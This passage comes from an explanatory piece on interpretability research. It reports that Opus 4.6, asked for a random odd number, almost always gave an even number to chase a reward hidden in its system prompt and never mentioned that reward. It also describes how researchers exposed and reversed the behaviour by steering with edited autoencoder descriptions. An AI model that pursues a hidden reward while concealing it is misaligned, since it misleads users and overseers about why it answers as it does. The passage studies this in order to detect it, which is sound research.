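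Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by changing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edited versions to steer the model at one token, as they had done with the rhyme. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The setup was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't appear in the public version of the model.

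The same procedure could test whether the professor's hint affected a particular answer. Researchers would edit a description so that the professor favours A instead of B, add the corresponding vector and see whether the answer changes. This could work even if the model doesn't represent the hint's effect.
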